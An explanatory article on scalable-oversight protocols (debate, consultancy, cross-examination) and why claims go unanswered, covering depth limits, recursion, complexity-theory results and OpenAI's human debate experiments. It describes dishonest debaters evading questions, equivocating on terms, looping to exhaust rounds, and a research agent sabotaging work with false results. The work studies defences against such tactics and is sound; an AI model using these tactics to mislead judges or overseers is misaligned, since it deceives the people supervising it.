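# Unanswered claims at the end of AI debates, cross-examinations and consultancies

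## What the oversight protocols are and how claims go unanswered

In debate, cross-examination and consultancy, a person or a weaker AI model supervises a stronger AI system by reading an exchange of arguments. In a debate, two AI systems (or, in some experiments, two people) argue opposing sides of a question and a judge decides between them. In a consultancy, a single adviser argues for one answer and the judge hears no opposing expert. In cross-examination, one side of a debate also questions the other or, in the AI version, a saved copy of the other that does not know what was said later in the debate. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems, and many later protocols are variations on that proposal.

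When such an exchange ends, the transcript (the part the judge sees) usually contains claims that no opponent has replied to. These are unanswered claims, whatever the reason for the missing reply. Some are true and had no good answer, while others are false, and the judge might have rejected them after one more sentence from the other side.

### Supervising a system that knows more than its supervisor

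Developers train many AI models partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people score or rank a model's outputs and training makes highly rated outputs more likely. This method depends on raters who can tell a good output from a bad one. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that when raters cannot tell true from false, the training produces models that sound truthful but may not be. Researchers call the problem of supplying accurate feedback to such systems scalable oversight.

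*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI agent that carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The project involves many decisions with several plausible options, and requirements that nobody thought to write down. One such requirement is that the agent should not compute hundreds of statistics on different subgroups and then build the paper around the most surprising one. An expert who reads only the finished paper may have no way of telling that this happened.

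Irving and colleagues motivate debate by considering tasks that are progressively harder to supervise. People can demonstrate some tasks. They can't perform others, such as a robot's backflip, but can still judge whether they were done well. For harder tasks, the judge can't see what is wrong with an answer unless someone points out the flaw. That criticism may itself be mistaken, so someone must be able to criticise it in turn, and so on. Irving and colleagues therefore propose a debate between two equally capable systems.

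The hope for debate rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If this is true, a debater who makes a false claim makes it easy for the opponent to win, so training debaters to win should teach them not to make false claims. The 2018 proposal acknowledges that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical question. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) consider a case where safety might depend on the answer. An AI agent doing research inside an AI company could sabotage the work by producing false results, and debate training is the main safeguard.

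An opponent need not rebut everything. In the social science example, suppose the agent defends a modelling assumption by saying that most published papers support it. The opponent can pick one of those papers and make it the whole subject of the next round. This narrowing, known as recursion, can continue until the dispute is small enough for the judge to settle. Irving and colleagues also use complexity theory to estimate how much such a game could decide in principle. The judge's protection still comes from the reply, or from the debater's expectation of one. If no reply was ever possible, the judge must assess the claim more or less unaided.

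### The formats, turn by turn

In the 2018 game, both debaters see a question and state their answers, which may be the same. They then take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks the debater who gave the most true and useful information, and one side's gain is the other's loss.

Later experiments usually fixed the sides in advance. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, assigned two language models opposite answers to a question about a story that the judge could not read. In each of three rounds, both models read the earlier arguments and wrote their next ones at the same time, within 150 words each. The judge then chose an answer. Michael and colleagues had used human debaters and a looser timetable. The judge first stated how probable each answer seemed, and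 both debaters wrote opening statements without seeing each other's. The judge, debater A and debater B then spoke in turn. On each turn, the judge either accepted a small penalty to continue or ended the debate.

Speeches can be simultaneous or alternating, and the order determines which claims nobody can answer. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, explain the difference using two debaters, Alice and Bob. When they alternate, Bob reads Alice's argument before writing his own in the same round. He has the last-mover advantage because he can rebut her final argument and she cannot rebut his. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, chose simultaneous turns because earlier work had found that alternating turns can bias a judge towards the second speaker.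 Simultaneous turns are fair to both debaters, but they leave the judge with two closing speeches that nobody can answer.

In proposer-critic debate, one side offers an answer and the other assesses or attacks it instead of defending a rival answer. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) uses a version of this on programming and logic problems. The proposer writes a solution, and the critic reads it and commits to agreeing or disagreeing. Both then give two rounds of simultaneous speeches, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. A critic who agrees has conceded the solution. A conceded claim is one that the opponent could have challenged but instead accepted, either expressly or under the rules.

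Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, used alternating turns on mathematics problems. In their shorter format, Alice gives a solution, Bob critiques it, and the judge decides before Alice can respond. The longer format adds a rebuttal by Alice, which Bob cannot contest.

Consultancy resembles debate but has only one expert. Michael and colleagues devised it as a worst-case version of RLHF. They assigned the consultant the wrong answer half the time, and the consultant and judge alternated until the judge chose to stop. They doubled the consultant's length limit so that each round contained as much argument as a round of debate. Khan and colleagues also doubled the limit, to 300 words per argument. The judge may ask probing questions, but only the consultant answers them. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend,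 so it is not forced to be dishonest, but the judge still has no second expert.

### A verdict and a training reward

People can use such an exchange to settle the question at hand, as the judges did in Khan and colleagues' study, where the debaters did not learn from the verdicts. They can also turn the verdict into a reward and train the debaters on it.

Kenton, Janzer and colleagues did the second. They sampled the judge eight times on each exchange and averaged the votes. If six of the eight votes went to Alice, she received 0.75 and Bob 0.25, before any penalties for length or format. They trained a single model to play both parts, favouring the speeches that scored higher in each role, and kept the judge fixed. Brown, Kirch and colleagues describe the same basic arrangement in their 2026 experiments, where the judge's choice of winner is used to train both debaters.

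Debate was originally proposed as a training method. Irving and colleagues note that once training is over, the system can state its answer without running a debate. Users would then be reading claims that no opponent has answered. Any reason to trust those claims would come from training, when opponents attacked similar answers and judges penalized the bad ones.

Beth Barnes ran debate experiments with human participants at OpenAI. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, she said that a transcript one debater seems to have won is evidence for that debater's answer only on the assumption that the other debater raised all the relevant criticisms. She said that one debate by itself gives no particular reason to believe the result, and that she expected training over many debates to produce correct answers.

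The harm from a missing reply therefore depends on how the protocol is used. When a judge only wants a verdict, accepting a false claim spoils one answer. In training, the model is also rewarded for the claim, and if the judge keeps accepting claims of that type, the model learns to make them. Elasky and colleagues add that endorsing a wrong answer is worse here than rejecting a right one, because the first error teaches the model that flawed reasoning is acceptable, while the second only withholds a reward. Because models learn from these rewards, experiments on debaters that haven't been trained to win are indirect evidence about training. Kenton and colleagues acknowledged this about their 2024 results, which they offered as a proxy.

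### The holiday example

Irving and colleagues illustrate their game with the question of where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If the judge could rank any two destinations correctly, the debate could stop there. Alice could win only by naming the best place, because Bob would beat any other answer by naming a better one. Here Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead.

But the judge has forgotten about the passport. On the third turn, Alice objects that the passport will not arrive in time for Bali. On the fourth, Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. This makes Bali possible again, so Bob wins unless Alice can answer him.

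If this debate had ended one turn earlier, Alaska would have won. The debaters and the facts about passports would have been the same, but Bob would have had no turn in which to mention the faster service, so the judge would have been left with a relevant, specific objection that appeared undisputed. If the debate had ended after the second turn, Bali would still have won, but the judge would not have thought about passports at all.

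A judge could feel sure at any of these points, but Irving and colleagues have the debate continue until one debater no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns. This rule matters for Bob's last claim, which also has no reply. If Alice has a fifth turn and resigns, she concedes that expedited service solves the problem. If a four-turn limit has cut her off, the claim is merely unanswered, and she might have said that the service is closed to new applicants that month. Unless the transcript records the resignation, the judge reads the same four statements in both cases.

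Irving and colleagues also propose checking that further argument is no longer convincing by the final statement. If each new statement still reverses the judge's opinion, the debate is not working. Experimenters can measure this by asking for the judge's opinion at several points during the debate. The holiday debate shows no sign of having settled by this test, because its verdict reversed on the third turn and again on the fourth.

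The debaters leave out much else about the two destinations, such as Bali's beaches or Alaska's pleasant summers. This is by design, since they follow a single line of argument and one who abandons it loses. If Alice had answered Bob's suggestion of Bali by switching to Hawaii, she would have admitted that Bali beats Alaska. It is therefore normal for some considerations to go unraised. An unanswered claim is different because a debater did make it and the judge has to weigh it.

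### Six ways a claim goes unanswered

Unanswered claims may look much the same in a transcript whichever of the following causes produced them, but the remedies differ. For example, another round would let a debater answer the other side's last speech, but a consultancy would still have no opponent to answer the consultant.

1. It came in the last speech. Had the holiday debate ended with Alice's passport objection, Bob could not have told the judge about the expedited service.
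2. The opponent ran out of room. Kenton and colleagues, in their 2026 training runs, put no word limit on the proposer's solution but held critiques to 150 words or fewer, which could keep the critic from saying enough.
3. The opponent missed it. In the human debates that Michael and colleagues collected, the debater with the correct answer sometimes overlooked evidence in the story that would have helped.
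4. The opponent could not find the flaw. In an illustration by Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update*, a dishonest debater argues that the enormous number RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some value X and none above it, and an opponent who knows that one of these claims must be false cannot reliably say which without being able to factor the number.
5. There was no opponent. A consultant defending the wrong answer about a story can quote it selectively, and nobody else who has read it is there to object.
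6. The judge stopped early. Some of the judges in the human debates ended the session immediately after changing their minds, so neither debater could respond to the reasoning behind the change.

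## Depth limits in debates that narrow to one claim

Recursion lets a few rounds of debate settle a long argument, because an opponent who disputes the conclusion must also dispute some part of its support. The debaters deliberately leave the rest of the argument unanswered. But the debate needs enough rounds to reach a part the judge can check, so the depth limit, the maximum number of times a debate may recurse, determines how much checking the judge must do.

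Irving and colleagues compare a debate to one path through a tree that contains every point and counterpoint. The tree may be far too large for anyone to read, but a path is short, and one chosen by two strong opponents is evidence about the whole tree. In human debating competitions, a side loses credit for every argument it fails to answer, so judges may find it strange that refuting one point is enough to win an AI debate. They may still believe a debater's moving argument after the opponent has shown that another of that debater's arguments is misleading.

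### Halving a 1,024-step argument

Some arguments seem impossible to shorten because each step depends on the one before. Irving and colleagues deal with these by having one debater state the result at the halfway point, so that the other can say which half contains the mistake. One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice says there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. Checking her total directly takes 1,024 steps, one for each number from 0 to 1,023. Under the halving rule, she must split the total, and she says 97 primes lie below 512 and 76 lie above. The judge confirms that 97 and 76 make 173. Since the total is wrong, at least one of the two counts is wrong, and Bob points to the upper one. Alice then splits that range, and they continue.

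| Rounds completed | Range in dispute | Numbers left to check | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1,023 | 1,024 | 173 | 172 |
| 2 | 768 to 1,023 | 256 | 38 | 37 |
| 4 | 960 to 1,023 | 64 | 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 1,008 to 1,023 | 16 | 5 | 4 |
| 8 | 1,020 to 1,023 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

After ten rounds, the debaters disagree only about whether 1,023 is prime. It equals 3 × 11 × 31, so Alice loses. In general, r rounds reduce N steps to N/2^r, so an argument twice as long needs one more round. An argument of about a million steps needs twenty rounds. If the debate ends early, each missing round doubles the number of steps left for the judge.

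With a depth limit of six, the judge would learn that Alice counts five primes between 1,008 and 1,023 and that Bob disagrees. Bob may know that Alice wrongly counted 1,023 as prime, but he has no round left to narrow the dispute to that number. The judge can still test all sixteen numbers, but testing only one at random gives a one in sixteen chance of finding the error. If the sixteen steps were contested points of physics or law, the judge might not be able to check any of them, and would have to go by which debater sounded more convincing.

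A debater who passes over one claim to recurse on another has not conceded the first. Alice's claim that there are 97 primes below 512 also received no reply, and it is true. But she could have reached the same total of 173 by claiming 99 below 512 and 74 above, which are both wrong, and Bob would still have picked only one of them.

### What extra rounds add in theory

To estimate how much a debate could decide, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a computer program that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. In this analysis a round is a single statement by one debater. With no statements at all, the judge can answer only the questions that such a program can solve by itself, the class P. With one statement from Alice, it can also answer questions whose solutions are easy to check once someone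 has supplied them, the class NP. If Bob may reply, Alice wins when

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

where q is the question and H is the judge's program. In words, she must find a statement x that the judge accepts whatever reply y Bob makes.

Each further statement adds another "there exists" or "for all" to the formula and moves the debate up one level of the polynomial hierarchy, a series of problem classes that starts with P and NP. A debate with a fixed number of rounds n corresponds to level n. If the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate corresponds to PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes finding perfect play in a turn-limited game of Go and simulating a physical process for exponentially many steps.

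This result assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play optimally. In the example with primes, Bob has to know which of Alice's counts is wrong, and no real system could work that out by counting when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Barnes and Christiano concluded in December 2020 that the assumption had made them too hopeful. They wrote that if the debaters are themselves limited to polynomial time, the judge can trust only conclusions in a much smaller class called MA. These are roughly the conclusions that a debater can support with a complete argument of manageable length, which a checker with access to random numbers can verify. For conclusions outside MA, an honest debater can get stuck, as in the RSA-2048 example.

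The theorem also gives no guarantee for a debate that ends early. Irving and colleagues choose a judge and a number of rounds to suit each problem in PSPACE, so a designer who fixes the depth limit first, perhaps because judges are expensive, can't rely on the result. They suggest a way for debaters to argue that the limit is too low. Suppose the debaters have 100 moves to settle who would win a long board game. Alice can claim that the game will go on too long to resolve, and they then play it, with Bob trying to finish quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob wins within 100 moves, he has shown that the question was answerable. If he doesn't, the judge has a reason to call the question unresolved. A debater has to win this argument to get credit for it, because otherwise claiming ignorance would be a good answer to every question. The method would still miss some cases, since Bob may be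 unable to show that Alice should have admitted ignorance.

How many rounds a problem needs also depends on what the judge is allowed to do. In the 1990s, complexity theorists studied contests between two opposing provers, called refereed games. Feige and Kilian let the judge communicate privately with each side and showed that a single round is then enough to reach PSPACE. With polynomially many rounds, such games reach EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time, according to the account of earlier work in *Rational Proofs with Multiple Provers* (2015). The power of games with a fixed number of turns, from three upwards, was still an open question when *Interactive proofs with competing teams of no-signaling provers* (2010) appeared. A designer of AI debates can't simply borrow the one-round result, because algebraic methods of this kind need a precise mathematical definition of the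 task, and nobody has one for human judgement (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, 2024).

### The recursive rules tested at OpenAI

In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe trying to make this narrowing work with people at OpenAI in late 2019. Their debaters argued about short, tricky physics problems, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts. The team wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time within ten minutes. Free-form debates fell well short of this, even with clever and motivated judges who spent about an hour on them. The dishonest debater dodged questions or pretended not to understand them, and the judge lost track of which objections had been answered.

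The team therefore wrote the recursion into the rules. At the start of a round, one debater defends a claim and the other defends an objection to it. The round then goes as follows:

1. Both debaters write an argument at the same time. It consists of two to four supporting claims, and the whole argument, including the statement it supports, must fit into 250 characters (about 40 words).
2. Both may then raise any number of objections to the other's argument, again within 250 characters in total. They can object to a single claim or to the way the claims fit together.
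3. If the depth limit is above zero, each debater concedes or challenges every objection to their own argument.
4. If a debater has challenged an objection and the depth limit is above zero, one challenged objection becomes the subject of a new round, and the limit falls by one. Whoever wins the new round wins the whole debate.
5. If the debaters have conceded every objection, or the limit has reached zero, the judge decides. The team calls this arbitration.

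Instead of making an argument, a debater may also cross-examine an earlier copy of the opponent and show the judge the answer.

The team's worked example also counts primes. One debater says there are nine primes up to 20, and the other says eight. They next dispute whether there are five or four up to 10, and finally whether there are two or one between 5 and 10. The judge only has to notice that 7 is the one prime in that last range.

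Physics questions rarely divide so neatly. An argument can consist entirely of true claims and still leave a false impression, so the honest debater may have no false claim to recurse on. Barnes and Christiano report that the team later gave every round a standing question about which answer is better, given everything said in that round. The honest debater can recurse on that question and explain why the true claims don't support the conclusion.

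### What the judge is told at arbitration

At arbitration, the judge receives all the rounds but is supposed to read those before the final one mainly to learn what the terms mean. The judge rules only on the last claim and the objection to it. Barnes and colleagues always told the judge that both debaters were trying their best to be convincing and that exactly one was trying to be helpful and truthful.

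The remaining instructions depended on why the debate had ended. If the depth limit was still above zero, the debaters had conceded every objection even though they could have contested it. In that case, the team told the judge to make two further assumptions. The first was that a debate about any conceded objection would more likely than not have ended with the judge accepting it. The second was that no other claim, including those nobody had attacked, was open to an obvious objection that the judge would probably have accepted.

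When the limit had reached zero, the judge received neither instruction. The debaters could still raise objections in that round, but they could no longer concede or challenge them, so the judge had to assess each objection on its merits.

The judge needs to know how much depth remained, because a transcript that ends in a concession may look the same as one that ends at the depth limit. In the holiday debate, for example, the transcript would look the same whether Alice resigned or ran out of turns. The team doubted even its instructions for concessions, because debaters have strategic reasons to concede or challenge.

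### Choosing the branch and paying for it

A round may produce several challenged objections, but the debate can follow only one, and the others stay in the transcript without a ruling. Barnes and colleagues had not settled how to choose, so to be cautious they let the dishonest debater decide. If honest debaters can win even under that rule, they should also win under more lenient ones. The rule is demanding because an honest debater who raises one sound objection and one that is merely plausible lets the opponent recurse on the weaker one.

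This choice was possible because the experimenters had assigned the wrong answer to one side. When developers train AI systems on questions that the developers themselves can't answer, nobody knows which debater is dishonest. In their later update, Barnes and Christiano discuss letting a randomly selected debater pick the branch. They describe how this can lead to looping, because whenever the dishonest debater gets to choose, it asks the same question again and recurses on that, so the debate may never reach anything the judge can understand.

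A depth limit would stop the loop but wouldn't recover the wasted rounds. If repetition used up half of the rounds in the 1,024-step example, ten halvings would take about twenty rounds. A debate limited to ten rounds would typically end with 32 steps still in dispute instead of one.

The remedy was a score penalty for recursion. At the end of each round, both debaters say whether they are willing to give up a small part of their score to choose the next branch. If only one is willing, that debater chooses. If both are willing, one is picked at random, and if neither is, the debate ends. Repeating a question now lowers a debater's score each time, while an honest debater who can see a flaw has good reason to accept the penalty for the few rounds it takes to reach it.

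Debates with payments can also end with claims unanswered because neither debater expects to gain more from another round than the fee for it. This can happen before the rounds run out and without either debater conceding anything. A judge who reads such a transcript should be more hesitant to infer that the remaining claims are true, especially if the fee was high.

### Honest debaters with limited computing power

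In their 2024 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues dropped the assumption that the honest debater has unlimited computing power. If solving a problem takes T steps, the honest debater in their protocols needs only slightly more, on the order of T log T, to win, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. They call this doubly-efficient debate because both the honest debater and the judge can do their parts with little work.

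One of their protocols is the halving game. Alice states what the computation looks like at its midpoint, Bob names the half that contains an error, and after about log₂ T rounds the judge checks one step. Another, which they describe as a form of cross-examination, needs almost no rounds. Alice writes out every step, Bob names one he says is wrong, and the judge checks only that step. Bob needs ten either-or choices to isolate one of 1,024 steps in the halving game, but here he can give the same information in one message, as a ten-digit binary number. Such a debate can't run out of depth before it reaches the disputed step.

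But Alice has to be able to write the whole argument down. The guarantee covers only problems whose complete written solution people could check, given enough time, so it excludes the exponentially long arguments that the 2018 theorem allowed. It also requires debaters who can accurately predict how a person would judge any step. The motivating example in the 2024 paper is a long legal contract written by an AI model. Lawyers could check every passage, but they can't do this for every training signal. If an opponent picks out the doubtful passage, the lawyers need to read only a little.

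Reaching a single step isn't always enough, because halving fails when the steps involve chance, as Irving and colleagues had noticed. In a weather simulation, Alice could choose the random disturbances so that every step looks plausible enough to pass the judge's check, while the outcome as a whole is wildly improbable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues devised a version of debate for such cases. Alice states how probable each possible next result is, and both debaters contribute to the random number that selects one, so she can't control the selection. Bob may stop the debate at any step. The judge then polls people about that step and compares their answers with the probability Alice gave. If she said that three-quarters of people would find a flaw in a particular study, for instance, she wins when the proportion who do is close enough to three-quarters.

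In this version the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict raises that rate. The number of human judgements no longer depends on the length of the computation, but it grows with the square of K, a measure of how far small changes in people's opinions could shift the result. An average over many opinions barely moves when a few of them change. But if the answer depends on whether the number of yes votes is odd or even, one changed vote reverses it, and the method does not reduce the number of human judgements needed.

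If Bob never stops the debate, the judge accepts Alice's final result. The same paper proposes this rule for a system in use after training, when no person is judging. Users would trust the first model's output, and the thousands of steps behind it, as long as the second model had not pointed out a flaw.

### How much the judge has to read

If Bob can point to an error, the judge may never read most of the transcript. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) calculated the smallest number of bits a judge must read to decide a debate correctly. They treat the problem as a circuit, a network of simple logical operations. Alice writes down the output of every operation, and Bob either accepts them all or gives the number of one that is wrong. The judge reads Bob's number and three more bits, which are Alice's output for that operation and its two inputs.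 For a circuit with s operations, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 13 bits for 1,024 operations.

They also proved that judges can't read much less. A judge who reads k bits, choosing each based on the earlier ones, can reach only about 2^k different positions across all possible readings. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, k must be at least log₂ n. For a question a million bits long this is about 20, the figure the paper gives for how much the judge reads. That figure is best read as a minimum; under the formula above, a circuit with a trillion operations would require 43 bits, though that is still very little reading. The transcript can be far longer than the part the judge reads, and the analysis again assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether judges could still read so little without that assumption, and whether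 the result holds in debates between real language models.

The October 2026 protocol by Li and colleagues is meant for an opponent who cannot tell which claim is false. In their social science example, Alice says that two-thirds of the published papers support her assumption, though a bare majority would be enough. If most of the papers don't support it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the papers, or a quarter of those she counts in her favour. Bob can pick one of the papers she counts at random and have at least a one in four chance of finding a false claim.

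Bob's chance of exposing a lie shrinks with every level of recursion. Li and colleagues use a number ρ (rho) for how easily a few wrong sub-claims could overturn a conclusion. Bob's chance of choosing a false sub-claim is at least 1/ρ in each round, so a single debate with d levels exposes a lie with a probability of at least 1/ρ^d. In the example, ρ is 4. With five levels, that minimum is 1 in 1,024, and at that rate it would take about 3,000 debates to have a 95% chance of catching Alice. This is far less work than checking everything, since 99 papers at each of five levels would make about 9.5 billion items. But one debate that Alice wins is almost no evidence that she was right. Extra depth makes the last claim easier to judge, but it also makes Bob more likely to have recursed into a part of the argument where nothing is wrong.

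Alice can make her argument more fragile by claiming that exactly 50 of 99 papers support her. One mistake would then reverse the conclusion, and Bob would have to check all 50. The protocol has a fixed ceiling for ρ, and she loses at once if her argument exceeds it. The number of judgements needed to find a flaw reliably still grows in proportion to ρ^d. Li and colleagues also proved that no other protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgement as a black box that only answers questions.

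The judge may not need an opponent if the argument can tolerate some mistakes. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that debate requires two equally capable systems, at least one of them truthful, and propose protocols in which a single system proves its result to the judge. These work when the result would stay the same even if a small fraction of the human judgements behind it were wrong. For a tolerance of 1%, the most efficient version needs on the order of a hundred spot checks, however many judgements there are in total. Many important tasks don't meet this condition. A contract with a thousand passages, for example, is sound only if every passage is, since one misplaced comma can cost millions. If a single passage is bad, an opponent who picks one at random would find it only once in a thousand debates, and a judge who makes a hundred spot checks would miss it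 nine times out of ten.

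## Cross-examination and the answers it can still fail to get

Narrowing a debate to one claim helps only if the claim keeps its meaning between rounds, and in the physics debates at OpenAI it often didn't. Barnes and colleagues began with free-text debates in which the two sides alternated statements of up to 350 characters, and the dishonest side soon learned to avoid committing to a definite position.

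In one of these debates, the honest debater asked whether the water level would still stay the same after an iceberg melted if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater, not wanting to answer, asked what "the density varying" meant and added a new question, which left the judge without an answer to the first. In many debates, each side ended up repeating the most compelling part of its case in slightly different words.

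Barnes told Filan that a more careful reader would not necessarily solve this. If two physicists each say the other has made a mistake, a judge who doesn't understand the problem can't tell which of them to press.

### One phrase, two incompatible steps

The recursive rules made debaters defend a particular claim, but the 250-character limit left little room to define terms. A dishonest debater could wait to see which part of the argument was attacked before deciding what its terms meant.

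The team's main example is an iceberg that contains a large air bubble and floats in a tub of water. Suppose Alice, the dishonest debater, argues that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement (the volume of water it pushes aside) increases, so the tub overflows. Her conclusion is false because the displacement stays the same. If the ice weighs 90 kilograms, it floats with 90 litres below the waterline, at first 80 litres of ice and 10 litres of air. Once water has replaced the air, the ice sinks until 90 litres of ice are below the waterline.

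| Meaning of "the iceberg" | Displacement before | Displacement after | Did it increase? | Would an increase make the water spill? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The ice alone | 80 litres | 90 litres | Yes | No, the ice only fills the space the air left |
| The ice and the air | 90 litres | 90 litres | No | Yes |

Alice needs a "yes" in both of the last two columns, and neither meaning gives her both. But if Bob disputes that the displacement increased, she can say she meant the ice alone. If he disputes that an increase would make the water spill, she can say she meant the ice and the air. Each defence is correct by itself, and a judge who concentrates on the final round hears only one of them. This resembles the motte-and-bailey fallacy, in which someone makes a strong claim and retreats to a weaker one when challenged.

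Bob can ask Alice what she means before he chooses which step to attack, or explain to the judge that her latest definition makes the other half of her argument fail. Both use up limited characters, and the explanation is hard to follow. Barnes and colleagues found that explaining sometimes worked, but not reliably. The judge can't just rule against whoever is ambiguous, because honest debaters also have to use short, imprecise descriptions.

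### Questioning a saved copy

Barnes first considered making debaters write down in advance every claim they might need. This was hopeless, because an opponent could take the argument in too many directions. Chelsea Voss, who had worked on a similar mechanism in complexity theory, suggested the solution, which was to put the question to a version of the debater that didn't know what came later. Barnes explained to Filan that a statement then means whatever its author would have said it meant right after writing it.

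Under the rules that Barnes and colleagues published, cross-examination works as follows:

1. Bob picks a claim, an objection or an earlier cross-examination answer that Alice wrote, and writes a question about it of at most 200 characters.
2. The system restores a copy of Alice from the moment she finished writing that text. The copy doesn't know what has happened since, or which part of her argument is now in dispute.
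3. The copy answers in at most 200 characters.
4. Bob can ask the same question several times, perhaps ten, and choose which answer to show.
5. The question and answer appear in the transcript in place of an argument from Bob, with a note of who was answering.

The questioning happens outside the main debate, so the judge spends time only on the exchange that Bob shows. Language models are easy to copy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that one can run several copies of a model, or query the same model without the debate's earlier messages in its context. Their definition also lets the judge question the copies, which can't communicate with each other.

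In the iceberg debate, Bob asks whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice alone or the ice and the air. If the copy's answer is usually the ice alone, he disputes the step from displacement to spilling. If it usually includes the air, he disputes the claim that the displacement increased, since the air escapes and does not sink.

Answering at random doesn't help Alice. Her copy must give one of the two answers at least half the time, and Bob picks the step that this answer makes false. If Alice then switches to the other meaning, he needs only one example of the more common answer to contradict her. The chance that ten attempts all fail to produce one is at most 1 in 1,024. Her remaining option is to have the copy refuse to choose.

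The strategy depends on Bob predicting what the copy will say. For this, the team relied on the debaters being copies of the same model, and Barnes added that they would share activations, the numbers a model computes internally as it runs. A reader of the write-up objected that identical copies might still know different things, because each could spend its effort on its own side of the argument. The reply was that a single model could be consulted twice, though this might not work.

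Debaters can also use cross-examination before the main dispute to get each other to commit to claims. If both debaters accepted a claim, judges could treat it as true, since they assumed that one debater was honest.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

The 2018 analysis puts the limit of ordinary debate at PSPACE, because a computer could work out the winner by trying every possible debate in turn, using about as much memory as one transcript takes up. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination raises the limit to NEXP, the class of problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution of up to exponential length in exponential time.

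Their illustration is a mathematical version of the iceberg. Alice gives a false result for a computation that takes 2^n steps and whose state (the contents of its memory) is too large to describe in full in the debate. She roughly describes the state at the start, midpoint and end of a stretch of the computation. Her description of the midpoint may fit exponentially many exact states that could follow from the start and exponentially many that could lead to the end, but none that does both. Whichever half Bob attacks, Alice can interpret her description to fit that half, so he can't isolate the faulty one with a manageable number of ordinary questions.

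Now suppose Bob can question a copy of Alice saved at the start of the debate. The copy favours one answer for each bit of each state, and these answers define a precise state S_k for every step k, although nobody writes the states down. Bob plays as if Alice had committed to them, and can always choose a half that contains a mistake. After about n halvings, the dispute is down to one step, from S_j to S_(j+1), and the judge can read the few bits involved.

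Alice must then say what those bits are. If she gives the copy's favoured answers, the judge can see that the step is wrong. If she gives a different answer for one bit, Bob asks the copy about that bit until it gives its favoured answer, then shows the judge the contradiction.

The gain arises because Alice can't tell her copy what she has said since. The two are like teammates with the same goal but different information. *Algorithmic Lower Bounds* (Demaine and Heroor, 2014) places team games of this kind in NEXP when the number of moves is bounded.

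Like the PSPACE theorem, the NEXP result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power. Bob must know which answer the copy favours for any of exponentially many bits, and be able to find the faulty half each time. Barnes and Christiano's later conclusion, that polynomial-time debaters can be trusted only on problems in MA, therefore applies here too. Barnes told Filan that the team never expected models to solve arbitrary NEXP problems, but hoped clever intuitions would let them solve some that looked intractable to people.

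Researchers also use "cross-examination" for simpler protocols in which Bob only points to an error in Alice's written computation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2026 that judges who read a logarithmic number of bits can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a limited amount of advice that depends only on the length of the question. Their proof doesn't show that questioning a saved copy works with real models.

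Training raises a separate difficulty. Alice does better if her copy anticipates the meaning she will need later and Bob does not, but all three are the same model. The team compares this to rock-paper-scissors between two pairs of identical players, in which partners have no secret way to coordinate and lose unless they choose the same move. Anything that helps a player predict their partner also helps the other pair. The team thought that the game had no equilibrium, meaning that whatever strategies the two sides used, at least one side would do better by switching, and that training on it might produce strange or unstable behaviour.

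### Backtracking and teams of two

People can't restore an earlier copy of themselves, so Barnes and colleagues devised two substitutes. In the first, debater B personally answers the cross-examination questions. If an answer surprises debater A, they return to the round the question was about, B confirms the answer, and they replay the debate from there, with A free to choose different moves. Once they get through a debate without backtracking, each could predict every answer they wanted to use, which has much the same effect as making both commit in advance.

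This requires good faith, because a debater who expects to lose could keep backtracking to stop the debate from finishing. Debaters must also explain their positions to each other well enough that they aren't constantly surprised. The team accepted these conditions because the human game was only meant to imitate a mechanism for AI systems.

The second substitute uses two teams of two. A and B debate while their partners, A* and B*, wait outside. The debaters can write notes, hidden from the judge, about what they mean. If A suspects that B has changed a definition to suit the later debate, A issues a challenge. B* reads the debate and notes only up to the disputed statement, then answers the same question as B. A* then reads the whole debate and both answers, and guesses which came from B*. If the guess is right, A's team wins.

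Readers pointed out that A* would be right half the time by guessing, so a team that expected to win less than half its debates would have reason to challenge even an honest answer. One reader suggested using yes-or-no questions and letting A win whenever B and B* disagreed. But a dishonest team could then ask something so obscure that two honest people might well answer differently, and B and B* could defeat the test by always saying yes.

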